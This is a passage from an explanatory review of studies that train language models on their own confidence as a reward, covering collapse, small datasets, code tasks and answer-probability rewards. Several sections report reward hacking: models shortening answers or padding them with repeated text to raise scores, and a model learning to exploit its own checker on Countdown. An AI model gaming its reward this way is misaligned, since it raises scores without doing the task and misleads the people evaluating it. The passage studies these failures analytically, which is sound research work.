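A KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. This is weak evidence against penalties in general, because one that small could hardly restrain the model. In the formula above, β = 0.005 allows the odds of the majority answer to grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰ in one round. A much stronger penalty tied to the original model would limit both the damage and the gains.

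When the researchers combined the settings that had helped most, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit, not an engineering problem. Their results support this for the settings they tried on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

The rewards failed in different ways. Training on sequence probability made answers too short, because a shorter answer such as "It is Paris" had a higher probability than "It is Paris, France". Negative entropy and average log probability led the model to pad its answers with repeated text, which becomes more predictable each time it recurs. With self-certainty and majority voting, performance declined slowly and didn't collapse within one pass.

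He et al. suggest that length normalisation would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. But average log probability, which is sequence probability normalised for length, was one of the two rewards that produced repetition. Normalising removed one way of raising the score without improving the answer, and models learned to raise it by repeating themselves instead.

### One problem at a time

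To find out whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, the researchers picked 25 problems at random from MATH500 and trained the same model separately on each one. Each run had 100 rounds of eight samples, with average log probability as the reward. After each round, they checked whether greedy decoding gave the right answer.

In 22 of the 25 runs, training didn't change whether the greedy answer was correct and only made the model more confident in it. In two runs the answer changed from wrong to right, and in one from right to wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the highest-scoring of the eight samples was usually correct. In the two runs that improved, it usually was, even though the greedy answer was wrong at first. In the run that got worse, the highest-scoring sample alternated between right and wrong. This agrees with the covariance condition for sharpening,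 under which training helps when the more likely outputs for the same prompt tend to be better.

The effect on other problems was less predictable. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong, and trained on each one separately. When the model stayed wrong on the training problem, its greedy answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right. The model had also learned to answer these two correctly when trained on them directly, so it was already close to solving them. Reinforcing an error on one problem can evidently make a model more confident on others, but two favourable test problems don't show how often that would help.

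### Small datasets and wrong majorities

The amount of training data made a large difference. The researchers trained with majority voting on random subsets of DAPO-17k, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps in every run. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. Across three repetitions, every run on 512 problems collapsed and no run on 32 did.

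He and colleagues think that overfitting protected the model trained on 32 problems, which saw each problem 600 times. In their view, it memorised a few answers without changing how it reasons in general. Consistent with this, it ended closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.057, while the model trained on 512 problems ended about twice as far away. A twofold difference seems modest for such different outcomes, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

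Test-time training benefits from the same effect. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved accuracy on that test and on AIME 2024, without a later decline. This may be why RENT and TTRL looked more promising in their original setting than intrinsic rewards do on large datasets.

In a more surprising experiment, researchers trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was wrong. They chose problems where a wrong answer appeared in more than 40% of 64 sampled responses. The majority answer was right for one or two of the problems at a few early steps, but for none after 100 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

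Those gains can't have come from learning the right answers to the training problems. An earlier explanation, which He and colleagues discuss, is that the first improvements under intrinsic rewards come from learning the expected output format. A base model could learn from wrong solutions, as well as right ones, to finish its solution and mark its final answer. If this explanation is right, some of the early improvement is not evidence that confidence tracks correctness.

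### What the timing of collapse predicts

Models differed greatly in how long they trained without collapsing. Under majority voting on DAPO-17k, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a much larger one, did not collapse during the run, and its rewards matched the true ones more than 80% of the time.

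They propose using this difference to choose which models are worth training with RLVR. Their measure, the *model collapse step*, is the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the rewards from known answers. Among seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary RLVR. The measure predicted these gains better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's success rate in 256 attempts and in one. With settings that hastened collapse, measuring all seven models took 1.19 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them with RLVR.

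The collapse steps were 14, 19 and 22 for three of the models and between 112 and 195 for the other four. A correlation over seven points in two clusters could reflect little more than a difference between weak and strong models. The paper also says the measure needs no labels, but its definition depends on when the rewards stop matching the right answers, so someone has to know those answers.

### Code, where certainty rose for right and wrong alike

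Majority voting is hard to apply to programs because two correct programs can share almost no text. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead tested four certainty scores as rewards: self-certainty, negative entropy, average log probability, and the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the output. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems, and trained another copy with GRPO using rewards from test cases. They mainly measured the share of problems solved in LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems.

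The copy trained on test results reached 15.4% at step 100. The copy trained on negative entropy peaked higher, at 16.6%, but at step 30. The copy trained on self-certainty peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200. By step 100, the average response under the certainty rewards had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while responses under the test-based reward still averaged about 5,300. In some other runs, responses under the certainty rewards grew to the length limit instead. The same model stayed stable under majority voting in mathematics, so collapse depends on the reward and the task as well as on the model.

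Jin and colleagues then measured how well certainty separated right programs from wrong ones, using eight responses per problem at step 105 and the statistic 2 × AUROC − 1. All four scores separated them better in the model trained on test results than in the one trained on self-certainty. Training on self-certainty had raised the scores of both right and wrong programs, which shrank the gap between them.

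As a hypothetical example, suppose right and wrong outputs are equally common, and the model's average confidence is 0.80 for right outputs and 0.50 for wrong ones. Weighting outputs by confidence gives the right ones 62% of the total weight. If training raises the averages to 0.98 and 0.95, that share falls to 51%. Training on a useful confidence score can therefore make it nearly useless as a training signal.

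The researchers repeated the comparison with larger models and longer responses. They also trained two of the models on random rewards, which carry no information about the output. The table shows success rates on the same version of LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Rewards from tests | Best certainty reward | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.5% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 41.5% | not tested |
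| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.1% | 17.1% | 15.5% |

The random-reward result for the 7-billion-parameter model was measured with a longer response limit than the other two figures in its row. For the smallest model, random rewards did slightly better than all four certainty rewards on this test, and also beat them on AIME 2024. Without a random-reward control, it is hard to tell from an early gain whether certainty itself was informative.

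Qwen3-4B was an exception, scoring almost seven points higher with self-certainty than with the test-based reward and keeping that advantage until training ended at step 105. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, the two rewards gave nearly equal scores, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Jin and colleagues suggest that certainty rewards can work once a model is capable enough. The larger coding model doesn't fit that explanation well, although it had a different kind of training and a shorter response limit. Qwen3-4B had no random-reward control, so it's unclear how much of its gain came from certainty.

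A small dataset protected the models less in code than in mathematics. Training directly on 279 LiveCodeBench problems slowed the decline, but with self-certainty, the success rate on those problems still fell from 16% to 10%. In mathematics, 128 problems were safe and 512 were not, so this dataset falls between the two.

### Rewards from the probability of a known answer

Another group of methods uses confidence together with an answer key. The model writes out its reasoning z for a question x, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the known answer y\*:

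R(z) = p(y\* | x, z)

This method suits questions whose answers are known but hard for a program to check, such as explanations in chemistry or law. Confidence here measures only how well the reasoning leads to an answer that someone else supplied, so unlike a majority vote, the method can't reward a wrong answer just because the model tends to produce it.

Training a model on its own confidence can compete with training it on checked answers. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results for Qwen2.5-7B from the developers of one such method, RLPR. RLPR averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for RLVR with rule-based checks and 40.9% for the untrained model. VeriFree, another method of this kind, averaged 49.4%.

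A confidence-based reward can be too low when the model words a correct answer differently from the answer key. If sound reasoning leads the model to write "one half" and the key contains "0.5", the probability of "0.5" may be low. Wordings competed for probability in the same way in the multiple-choice tests. In *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026) address this by showing the model the answer before it writes some of its reasoning, so that the reasoning leads to the expected wording. The model won't see the answer after training, so a KL penalty keeps the reasoning in training close to what the model would write from the question alone. They report an improvement of 12.4% over the base model and 2.3% over the best earlier method that needed no checker.

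Kao and colleagues found a second weakness in long reasoning. On two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, the gap between the rewards for traces that ended in right answers and those that ended in wrong answers narrowed as the reasoning got longer. The rewards within each group of samples also became more alike.

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so two samples with rewards of 0.990 and 0.991 produce updates as strong as two with rewards of 0 and 1. Once rewards are nearly equal, noise can determine which reasoning the model learns from. Reasoning also tends to get longer during training, which would make the problem worse.

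The paper's theoretical explanation splits the log of the reward into two parts:

log p(y\* | x, z) = −W_n + ρ(z)

W_n is the model's expected entropy over a stretch as long as the answer, after n tokens of reasoning. It is the same for all reasoning of that length, while the remainder, ρ(z), depends on the particular reasoning. Kao and colleagues assume that the average entropy per token eventually stops rising, and that the difference in ρ between two reasoning traces of similar length disappears as the traces get longer. They then prove that, at most lengths, the two rewards become nearly equal.

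The argument depends mainly on the second assumption. For two traces of the same length, W_n cancels, so assuming that the remainders agree is the same as assuming that the rewards agree. The case therefore depends on the experiments, and question difficulty may affect their results. Hard questions tend to produce longer reasoning, and if every attempt at a question fails, the rewards in that group will be similar at any length.

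The proposed remedy avoids questions on which the model is very uncertain before reasoning, and penalises length when all the samples for a question are long and have similar rewards. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it averaged 58.0% across seven benchmarks, compared with 56.2% for RLPR. After 320 steps, it had used 0.75 billion tokens, compared with RLPR's 1.99 billion. But accuracy on the graduate-level questions in GPQA-Diamond fell from 43.4% to 40.7%, possibly because hard questions need the long reasoning that the method discourages.

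### Outside checks and confidence weights

The most direct remedy is to take the reward from something other than the model, such as a compiler or a test suite, whose results don't depend on the model's confidence. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, training with test cases stayed stable with 8, 12 or 16 samples per problem. Test cases also allowed heavier use of each batch. Training with them peaked at 17.8% with three passes over every batch and a looser limit on update size, while three passes with negative entropy as the reward lowered the final result to 8.3%.

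Tests take time to write and run, and large software projects often lack good ones. One compromise is to begin with certainty rewards and switch to tests later. When the self-certainty model was switched to test-based rewards at step 50, it reached 15.1% after 40 more steps. This was about the same as using tests from the beginning, so the early switch saved some testing but didn't produce a better model. Switching at step 105 gave only 12.0%. The model trained on negative entropy recovered better from an equally late switch, reaching 14.8%.

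Checking can also help when the model checks its own answers, if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. trained two Qwen3 base models on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed an expression and then, with a separate prompt, judged whether it met the rules. Both models improved far more with this judgement as the reward than with average log probability. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the model learned to exploit its own checker, but they recovered and true performance kept rising.

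The paper groups this method with external rewards, although the verdict still came from the model being trained. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, whereas its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both and improved from above 60% to over 80%. The experiment is good evidence that the method can work when answers are easy to check, but it can't show that a model could judge an essay or a proof as reliably as it checks a sum.

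For tasks without an outside check, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, keep the model's own judgements but reduce the influence of uncertain ones. A single model writes questions, rates their validity, answers them and judges the answers. The calibration rewards described earlier adjust the confidence a model states, using known outcomes. Here confidence helps to decide how often the model practises a question and how large each update is. An update on an answer has the weight

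w = v × c_V × c_J

where v is the question's validity rating, c_V the model's confidence in that rating and c_J its confidence in the verdict on the answer. The method keeps w between 0.1 and 1.

A low weight limits the damage from an uncertain mistake, but a confident mistake still counts almost in full. The confidence formula makes this more likely. Confidence for each token of the judgement is 1 minus the ratio of its entropy to the maximum possible, which is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a judge split evenly between "correct" and "incorrect" would still have a confidence of 0.94 for that token. Most tokens in a judgement are probably near certain, so averaging over all of them would bring the values even closer together. The weights may therefore vary more with the validity rating than with confidence.

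The reported results are hard to rely on. Wei and colleagues say that training raised Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, from 44% to 95% on MMLU and from 26% to 97% on a reasoning benchmark. That would put it ahead of the untrained Qwen3-4B, which scored 93% and 75%, and gains this large suggest a problem with the evaluation. The figures for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct are more believable. Its average over ten general benchmarks rose from 54.6% to 62.5%, while a similar method that uses the model's judgements without confidence weights reached 60.3%.

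Wei and colleagues also compared their confidence-weighted method on code with AZR, which generates its own problems too but runs Python to check the answers. The confidence-weighted method had the better average for two of the four models, and AZR was slightly ahead for the other two. The researchers had expected AZR to do well on code, because running a program is a more reliable check than a model's confidence.
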